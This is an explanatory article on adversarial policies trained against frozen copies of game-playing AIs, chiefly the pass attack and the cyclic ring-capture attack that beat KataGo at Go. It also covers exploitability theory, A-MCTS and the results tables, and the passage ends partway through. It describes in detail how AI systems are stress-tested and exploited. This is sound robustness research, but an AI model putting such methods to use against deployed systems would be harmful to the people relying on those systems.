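# Exploits found against superhuman game-playing AIs by training against frozen copies

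## What does it mean to exploit a stronger player?

In game theory, exploiting a player means choosing moves that profit from that player's mistakes, even if the same moves would fail against anyone else. A weaker player can also exploit a stronger one. Programs that play far better than any human have lost to opponents who are much weaker by every ordinary measure, because those opponents had found mistakes the programs reliably make.

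The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, a free program that now plays well above the level of the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won about 97% of its games. This second program plays poorly against other opponents. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

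Here, the victim is the program under attack, whose way of playing stays fixed, and the adversary is a player trained only to beat the victim.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Black starts, and stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A large capture usually decides the game.

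A group of stones survives by making eyes, which are empty points that it encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can surround it from outside and then play in the eye, taking its last liberty. This fails against two separate eyes because the opponent can fill only one per turn, and a stone in either eye would have no liberties while the group still had one. A group that has two eyes, or can certainly make them, is alive. A group can also survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, though it may stay on the board for many more moves because neither player needs to play out the capture.

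A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones plus its territory, the empty points that only its stones surround. White gets a bonus for moving second. In the games of Wang and colleagues it is 6.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these experiments, the board is scored automatically, so a stray stone that humans would have removed can still cancel the territory around it.

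### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by self-play. The program plays against itself, learns from the games, and uses what it has learned in the next ones. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

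At the centre is a neural network that takes in a board position and gives two main outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move. The value is an estimate of the chance of winning from that position. KataGo could simply play the move with the highest policy probability, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked would then play like a weak professional. Normally it looks ahead first, by tree search. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. Then it starts again from the top. At each step down the tree, Wu has the search pick the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

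$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value found so far below the move, *P(c)* is its policy probability, *N(c)* is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the root is the total of these counts for all the candidate moves. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability, and shrinks as a move is tried more often. After the search, the program generally plays the move it tried most often.

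The usual measure of how much KataGo searches is visits, the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues put the superhuman level at roughly 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 64 for later versions. More visits make KataGo stronger, but the search still relies on the network's estimates at the end of each line. If those estimates are wrong for a whole type of position, searching further helps only once it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

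During training, the policy learns to match the moves the search favored, and the value learns to predict who won. Search plays better than the network alone, so the network is always learning to imitate a somewhat stronger version of itself. Wu's main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games, and a much longer run on volunteers' computers followed.

### Best response and exploitability

Suppose that one player's way of playing is fixed. Of all the possible ways to play against it, the one with the best average result is the best response. Exploitability compares this result with the value of the game, which is what a player would get if both sides played perfectly:

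$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here π is the fixed player's strategy, *u(σ, π)* is the average result of an opponent who plays σ against it, and *v* is the value of the game for that opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes the same idea from the fixed player's side, as how far that player falls short of the game's value against the opponent that does best against it. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

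In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Reply | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, since mixing in other replies would only lower the average. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25. But a player who always plays paper loses every round to one who always plays scissors, so the exploiter's exploitability is 1, four times its victim's. Perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, but it doesn't beat the rock-heavy player on average either. Timbers and colleagues point out that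 it would only tie on average with someone who always played rock.

Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has around 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. But any opponent's win rate against the victim gives a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well. Without draws, perfect play always produces a win for the same colour, so two perfect players who swap colours after each game would each win half their games. The value is therefore 50%. An adversary that wins 97% of its games with colours alternated exceeds that by 47 percentage points, so the victim's exploitability is at least 47 points, out of a possible 50.

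A highly exploitable program can still be a strong player. Suppose a program always gives the same reply in the same position and has lost one game with each colour. An opponent can beat it every time by replaying those two games, so it is as exploitable as possible, however well it plays otherwise. Timbers and colleagues give a similar example from chess, in which a strong player with a single losing line has the same exploitability as one that always resigns. They propose also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Wang and colleagues also track the compute their attack uses, partly to rule out the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than its developers did. They assume that KataGo has weaknesses, since no computer can play Go perfectly, and wanted to know whether an attacker could find one with little compute and without becoming good at Go.

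### Cycles, and why ratings miss them

Amateurs beat the adversary, which is evidence that it had not become good at Go. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the results form a cycle. This is called non-transitivity. The rock-heavy player is also part of a cycle. It loses to always-paper, which loses to always-scissors, which loses on average to the rock-heavy player.

Ratings leave no room for cycles. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, gives each player one number, *R*, and derives the chance that A beats B from the difference:

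$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, searching with 512 visits per move, had a rating of about 4,500 when the best human was rated 3,845. The Elo formula then gives the best human about a 2% chance of beating it, and a 17-kyu player practically none. They acknowledge that the estimate assumes transitivity among strong players.

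When that assumption fails, a player's rating depends on who plays whom, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. In the Go cycle, the adversary could get two very different ratings, each a correct summary of the games behind it. If the adversary played only KataGo, and KataGo otherwise played humans, a 97% win rate would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo and make it the highest-rated Go player in the world. On the public server, the adversary played ordinary members instead and was rated 17 kyu.

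A rating also averages over the opponents a player happens to meet. A program might win 99% of its games against every opponent except one, and always lose to that one. If it meets that opponent once in a thousand games, its overall score is 98.9%, and no one would notice the weakness from its rating. Exploitability describes how the program does when it meets that opponent in every game.

The Go result shows that cycles can matter at KataGo's level, although there were good reasons to think they would not matter much. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains cycles of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, but these involve very weak play. They hypothesize that non-transitivity is widest at low to middling skill and narrows towards the top, like the shape of a spinning top, so that skill decides almost everything among the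 strongest players. In a simplified version of their model, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. This model fits the Go result badly because a cycle can exist only inside a single layer, so KataGo would have to be in the same layer as a novice. The hypothesis may still describe games between strong players who are trying to play well, but it gives little reason to think a strong player is safe from a weak one who is trying to do something else.

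### Why theory favoured self-play

Older theory supported the same conclusion. In fictitious play, a 1951 model of learning, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other responds with paper, the first eventually switches to scissors, and each move's share of play approaches a third. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) summarises the general result that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. In these games, an equilibrium leaves nothing to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that self-play can be proved to reach such an equilibrium when the game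 is zero-sum and the players can see everything, as in Go, but that in games such as poker it may keep cycling through strategies.

In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the player and gains from any weakness it finds. Intuitively, an exploit that is easy to find should come up during training, make the program lose some games, and disappear as the program learns from those losses. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

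But KataGo's training differs from the idealised process. Fictitious play answers the opponent's whole history with a best response, or something close to one, while KataGo makes many small improvements on its current self and learns from a moving window of recent games. In Wu's main run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it. That test would be enough if a version that beats its predecessor also beat all the earlier ones. Self-play assumes this, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, but it can be false in a non-transitive game. Beating its predecessors is also only weak evidence that a network can beat kinds of opponent that never appeared in training.

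Wu built in some protection. During self-play, random noise makes up a quarter of the policy at the start of each full search, so the program tries moves it would otherwise ignore and can discover surprising good ones. The noise seems much less likely to produce an opponent that follows a strange plan for a hundred moves when the network rates nearly every one of them as bad. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Other training methods aim more directly at play that nobody can exploit, but they need more computing.

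### What a frozen copy gives an attacker

A frozen copy is a copy of a program that no longer learns. Its moves may vary from game to game, but its strategy stays the same. Timbers and colleagues note that once one side's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a problem for a single learner, because the opponent's replies are part of the environment. Ordinary learning methods then apply. A trick that works against a frozen copy keeps working, so the attacker can build on it, whereas in self-play the other side may learn to counter it. Losing uses only computing time, so an adversary can lose many thousands of games while it looks for a way to win.

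A human master who lost to an odd trick would study it afterward, but most game programs do not learn from their losses because their developers leave them unchanged between versions. Wang and colleagues mention this as a reason for caution about the ratings of programs on public servers, where people can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it.

The attacker in their study also has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't see the weights, the internal numbers that determine what the network computes. This lets it predict the victim's likely replies in positions that have not yet come up, and plan around those replies. It has no other privileges, and in the game it can only place stones or pass. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has at least this much access. An attacker could have had more access to KataGo,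 because Wu publishes the weights.

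## How is an adversary trained against a frozen copy?

The attacker rewards the adversary whenever it beats the frozen copy, and training makes the actions that led to wins more likely. Researchers tried this on simulated robots a few years before the attack on KataGo.

### Beating simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that OpenAI researchers had trained to control humanoid robots in two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie. In Sumo Humans, each robot tries to stay standing until the other falls. The programs had learned by playing old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

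The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. The attackers could see which actions the victim chose but not the workings of its network. The adversaries did not look ahead. The win rates below are against the median victim in each game and come from slides by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues on *Adversarial Policies*.

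| Game | Ordinary opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the adversary never stands up. When it plays the blocker, it lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lose to any unfamiliar opponent by having them play opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. In most cases, then, being unfamiliar was not enough to beat the victim, and the adversary's particular posture mattered.

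In another test, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. This raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. The results also form a cycle: the adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the adversary.

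The attack worked less well in Sumo Humans, where a robot loses if it falls over. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim, though a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

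They then retrained the runner, with half its games against the adversary and half against an ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack, a new adversary won at least as often as the old one had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, took its need for contact as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust. He also thought it would be hard to find such weaknesses by hand, because the adversaries don't look like challenging opponents.

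Wang and colleagues call these victims subhuman and point out that in such games an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A running robot has to keep its balance at every moment, while a Go program chooses from a limited set of moves and can look ahead. The robot results therefore did not show whether the same method would beat a program at KataGo's level.

### Training against KataGo

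Wang and colleagues combined this kind of attack with KataGo's own training method to train two main adversaries. The pass-adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early by passing. The researchers then blocked this exploit by preventing KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and repeated the attack. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which captures large ring-shaped groups.

The training procedure, victim-play, replaces KataGo's self-play games with games between the adversary and a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary searches with 600 visits per move and learns from these games as KataGo learns from self-play, except that it uses only positions from its own turns. Learning from the victim's turns as well would teach it to imitate the victim.

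By the researchers' measurements, evaluating a position with the adversary's small network takes about one forty-eighth of the computation that the strongest victim's network needs. The adversary starts with random weights and no information about Go beyond the legal moves. Gray-box access doesn't include KataGo's weights, so the attackers could not copy them, but they also saw an advantage in starting from scratch. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better Go player, while one that starts with random weights is more likely to find strange ways to win.

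The disadvantage is that a random player loses almost every game. If every game ends in a loss, the network can't use the results to tell good moves from bad ones. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board and what the opponent will play next. These vary from game to game even when the winner doesn't, so the adversary can learn from its losses how stones live, die and surround territory, and use that knowledge once it has a chance of winning.

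Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents, so that the adversary would start winning sooner. KataGo's developers have released checkpoints, or saved copies, from its entire training history. The pass-adversary faced six of these, all without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved to the next checkpoint whenever its win rate passed 50%.

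The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. It started against checkpoint 39, whose network was as small as the adversary's own, and worked through eleven checkpoints without search. The victim's network then stayed the same while its search grew from 2 visits per move to 4, 8, 16 and eventually 131,072. From the 2-visit stage onward, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance. The later stages required a lot of computation for each of the victim's moves. The whole run took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on, but used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

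A Go expert on the team examined games from throughout this run and found that the adversary's methods changed with its opponents:

- Early on, it won through a variety of short traps, with no consistent plan that a human could identify.
- After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and then capturing it. This rarely worked against a victim that searched.
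- From about 270 million steps, it mostly used ring-shaped groups, but it kept struggling against search until nearly 500 million steps.
- Towards the end, its traps became longer, leaving more moves between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture.

One would expect the curriculum to produce longer traps, since a victim can easily find a short one by looking ahead. In a sample of games that an earlier version of the adversary won against a victim with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. For the finished adversary against a victim with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Part of that difference may be a selection effect, because a victim that searches more escapes the shorter traps, which removes those games from the adversary's wins.

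### Predicting the victim's replies

KataGo's tree search assumes that the opponent judges positions as KataGo does and chooses the reply that is worst for KataGo. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same program, but in victim-play it would cause the adversary to overlook traps that work on the victim, because the search would predict that the victim avoids them.

Wang and colleagues developed adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. Within the search tree, it chooses the adversary's moves in the usual way but uses the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies. Its averages exclude positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. This fits the training, in which the adversary's network learns only from its own turns.

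Suppose, with invented figures, that the adversary can set a trap. If the victim misses it, the adversary wins. If the victim answers correctly, the adversary has only a 10% chance of winning. A safe move would give it a 50% chance. Suppose also that the adversary's own network gives the correct answer a probability of 70%. Using that as the prediction, the trap is worth

$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 1 = 0.37$$

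and the adversary should play safe. An ordinary search would rate the trap even lower, because it would concentrate on the correct answer as it went on, and the estimate would fall towards 0.10. But if the victim's network gives the correct answer a probability of only 2%, the trap is worth

$$0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 1 = 0.982$$

and the adversary should set it. The break-even point is a victim that answers correctly about 56% of the time.

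The prediction can also overvalue the trap. If the victim searches before moving, it might find the correct answer 60% of the time, although its network alone would find it only 2% of the time. The trap is then worth 0.46, less than the safe move, but the adversary's search will value it at 0.982 if it uses only the victim's network. The three versions of A-MCTS deal with this problem to different degrees.

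| Version | How it predicts a reply | Accuracy | Cost per predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample (A-MCTS-S) | Draws a move from the victim's policy | Nearly exact if the victim doesn't search, otherwise underestimates it | One run of the victim's network |
| Symmetry-averaged (A-MCTS-S++) | Averages the policy over rotated and reflected boards, then draws a move | Matches KataGo's default behaviour without search, otherwise underestimates it | Up to eight runs |
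| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | Runs the victim's whole search | Exact apart from randomness in the search, if the settings match | As many runs as the victim has visits |

KataGo averages over rotated and reflected boards because its network can give slightly different answers for equivalent positions. Copying this step made no difference to the cyclic-adversary's win rate. Simulating the victim's search can matter much more. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary won 15% of games with the sample version and 88% with the recursive version, which does this. But the recursive version soon becomes impractical. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, choosing one move would take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

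Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with the sample version, even in the late stages when the victim was searching heavily. The adversary's search still assumed a victim that didn't search, but its network learned from games against the victim that did, so its value estimates could make up for some of the error. An earlier version of the cyclic-adversary did better with recursive search, but the final version did not against victims with up to 128 visits, the highest number at which the researchers compared the two methods.

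Against stronger victims, the adversary still lost some games because of the wrong prediction. Sometimes it could have captured the ring-shaped group at once but played elsewhere, apparently because its search predicted that the victim would not defend. The victim then saved the group and won. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had held a winning position. The researchers ran the recursive version on these five positions with a reduced simulation of the victim's search. Simulating 10 visits found the winning move in two of them, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 in all five. A rough simulation of the victim's search can therefore be useful with a small part of the computation a full one needs.

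### Learned best responses to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method at DeepMind. They designed it to estimate exploitability in many games, including poker, where the search must also account for the opponent's hidden cards. In Go, it works much like the sample version of A-MCTS. The learner plays against a frozen victim and predicts the victim's replies from its policy, even though the victim chooses its moves by searching.

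The test opponents were replicas of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move. Without a curriculum, the learner won about 20% of its games against a standard replica and 40% against one whose value network had been trained differently. The second replica won about 77% of games between the two, so a developer choosing by head-to-head results would have picked the program that was easier to exploit.

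Timbers and colleagues then added a curriculum that raised the victim's search from 1 visit to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and they report a resulting win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published training curves as showing 90% against a victim without search and 65% at 800 visits. Either way, the curriculum made the attack far more successful, although the victim's checkpoint stayed the same throughout.

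This victim's strength is harder to judge because the program is proprietary and has no record of games against humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its level by comparing it with programs of known strength. Depending on the comparison, their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. Their own attack beat KataGo at settings well above that range.

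Timbers and colleagues also checked how close their method comes to a true best response. In games small enough to calculate the exact answer, it usually achieved at least 95% of the possible gain. In large games it can miss much more. Against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won about 1.3 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand, while an older method written specifically for poker had won about 4 when its early-round betting was restricted. The two tests used slightly different versions of Slumbot, but the gap is large enough to show that a learned adversary can miss most of a weakness. A victim that withstands this kind of attack may therefore still be easy to exploit.

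### Telling an exploit from stronger play

To rule out that their adversary beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, Wang and colleagues looked at how much computing it needed and whether it lost to players whom KataGo would beat.

A GPU-day is one day of work by a V100, a type of graphics processor. Training took about 20 GPU-days for the pass-adversary and about 2,223 for the cyclic-adversary, compared with at least 15,881 for KataGo. In play, the adversary also searched far less than its strongest victims did. Low training compute alone does not identify an exploit, since a more efficient training method could also produce a stronger Go player with little compute. KataGo had overtaken two other leading programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days. That is less than a quarter of the cyclic-adversary's total, although much of that total went into the victim's search. The cyclic-adversary's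 compute in particular may have been enough to train a strong player.

Wang and colleagues therefore also required a cycle, in which a third player loses to the victim but beats the adversary. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, was this third player and won all four published games, playing each colour once against each adversary. He beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, lists his margins against the pass-adversary as 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections.

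The adversaries were at a disadvantage in these games because their search still predicted KataGo's replies, not a human's. Part of their poor play may come from setting traps that no human would fall into. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the results, because the adversaries also do badly against many versions of KataGo. The pass-adversary had beaten the much weaker checkpoint 127 earlier in its curriculum, but its win rate against that checkpoint fell to about 22% as it trained against the strongest version. It was therefore not getting better at Go in general.

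## How did trained adversaries beat KataGo?

### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the attackers worked, describes the method in *Pass attack*, a page of sample games. The adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and places a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

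The games are scored automatically under Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave the adversary's stray stones on the board. These stones prevent the open area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo has no stones in the adversary's corner, so that corner still counts for the adversary.

In a made-up example, a game stops after 150 moves without any captures. The adversary, as Black, has 55 stones around a corner with 60 empty points, and 20 more scattered through KataGo's area. KataGo, as White, has 75 stones, and the remaining 151 points are empty.

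| Method of counting | Adversary | KataGo, with the 6.5-point bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans first remove the 20 stray stones | 115 | 252.5 | KataGo wins by 137.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor, with the stray stones left in place | 135 | 81.5 | Adversary wins by 53.5 |

The strongest pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%, against KataGo without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of what Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training used. In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move before passing, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it then passed and lost by an average of 86.

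A neural network can judge these positions correctly. Near the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo's. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the games looked too different from the ones KataGo had trained on. They also tried crude attacks, such as playing random moves along the edge of the board. The random edge moves won 45% of games when KataGo had Black and did not search, mostly because of White's bonus, and almost none when KataGo had White. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

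### Did it beat KataGo or the scoring rules?

Many Go players were unimpressed when the attack appeared in November 2022. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), an Online Go Server forum thread, one player wrote that the attackers had "just beat the server, or the ruleset". Two humans looking at the final board would have agreed that KataGo had won. A commenter in xutw21's Reddit thread compared the work to a research paper about a bug report.

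Some of the critics wrongly assumed that KataGo had trained under different rules, or that it passed early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and no rule set was more common in its training than the one used in these games. That rule set differs slightly from plain Tromp-Taylor because it removes enemy stones from pass-alive territory before scoring. Territory is pass-alive if a player would keep it even by passing on every turn. KataGo's area didn't meet this standard when it passed, so the enemy stones there stayed on the board. Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo pass sooner for human opponents. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic withdrew the claim about different rules after checking the definition of pass-alive.

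A stronger objection was that KataGo is not designed to play without search. Even a short search can reveal that if KataGo passes, its opponent can pass too and win. When KataGo used 16 visits per move, the adversary won only 8% of games, even when it simulated KataGo's whole search. At 32 visits or more, the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all.

The first version of the paper had made a stronger claim, a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. According to a commenter on LessWrong, Wu could not get KataGo to make the losing pass when it used even a tiny amount of search. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches, which produced the lower figures. Wu also objected on Reddit to calling KataGo nearly superhuman at 64 visits, because that holds only for positions like those that arise in self-play.

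Gleave replied in the same thread that some strong programs play without search. One is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. That is a good reason to study how a network plays without search, but the pass attack gave ordinary KataGo users little reason to worry.

### Blocking early passes

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, where extra stones would use up its own groups' liberties. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which confirms that its earlier wins came from KataGo passing.

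The defence made KataGo slightly weaker. Against the undefended version, the defended one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both sides used 2,048 visits. The defence also created a new weakness in standoffs called seki, where opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. A player with no other useful move should pass, but the defence usually prevents KataGo from passing. In one position, the undefended version passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5.

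Wang and colleagues found this flaw when they trained an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint. It consistently set up such standoffs to beat the defended version, but lost to the undefended one. An adversary trained against the defended version might therefore exploit only the defence. The researchers also trained the cyclic-adversary against the defended version, starting from random weights, so they tested it against both versions.

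### A cyclic game, stage by stage

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one game between an earlier version of the cyclic-adversary (White) and the defended KataGo (Black, 1,600 visits). Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, provides the commentary. He had been one of the critics in the Reddit thread, where he first suspected that the pass attack exploited the rules more than the program.

1. **The inner group.** The adversary opens with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, because it has no room for two eyes.
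2. **The ring.** KataGo's stones surround the small group until they loop round and connect to themselves. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that KataGo's strength there makes it more willing to ignore the adversary's later moves nearby.
3. **The encirclement.** From move 74, the adversary uses its "dead" stones as part of a larger plan. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the ring from outside and cuts it off from KataGo's other groups.
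4. **The capture.** Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the ring cannot escape.

The small inner group is dead only if the ring around it survives. Normally KataGo can capture the inner stones and use the space for eyes, but this takes several moves. Once the adversary has closed off the outside, each side races to fill the other's liberties. If the ring runs out of liberties first, the adversary captures it and the inner stones live. In this game, play continued for another 109 moves and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

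In a typical loss, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In one game at 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. These swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone, so the search may have found the danger on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

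### How often the attack worked

The adversary used 600 visits per move in every test below. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit the result.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Undefended | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
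| Defended | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The results against the undefended version show that the attack does not depend on the rule against early passing. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

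The last two figures are much less certain, since each comes from only 50 games. The five-game difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance. The whole of the last interval is above 50%, so the adversary very probably beats KataGo more often than not at ten million visits.

Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games, the researchers ran the search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play somewhat for a given number of visits. A search of this size is still realistic for serious competition. Wu wrote on Reddit that competing programs typically use between several million and tens of millions of visits per move.

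The adversary was winning most games against the defended version of KataGo well before the end of the adversary's 2,223 GPU-days of training. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's total, it won 64.6% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it won 94%. The last thousand GPU-days raised its win rate at that setting by less than two percentage points, although by then it was training against victims that searched much more.

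Few of the games are close. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up one large capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails. The attack also needs space, and in tests on smaller boards the adversary won only on those of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it builds rings.

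Pelrine examined ten games that an earlier version of the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary got KataGo to form a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four games, the adversary missed a chance to capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may not have detected the threat, because most of these moves were also normal ways to finish a game with a large lead.

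### What more search changes

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this alone does not prove that KataGo evaluates rings better with more search. It may form fewer of them. The adversary also predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo uses search.

To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. They then gave it more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

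| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

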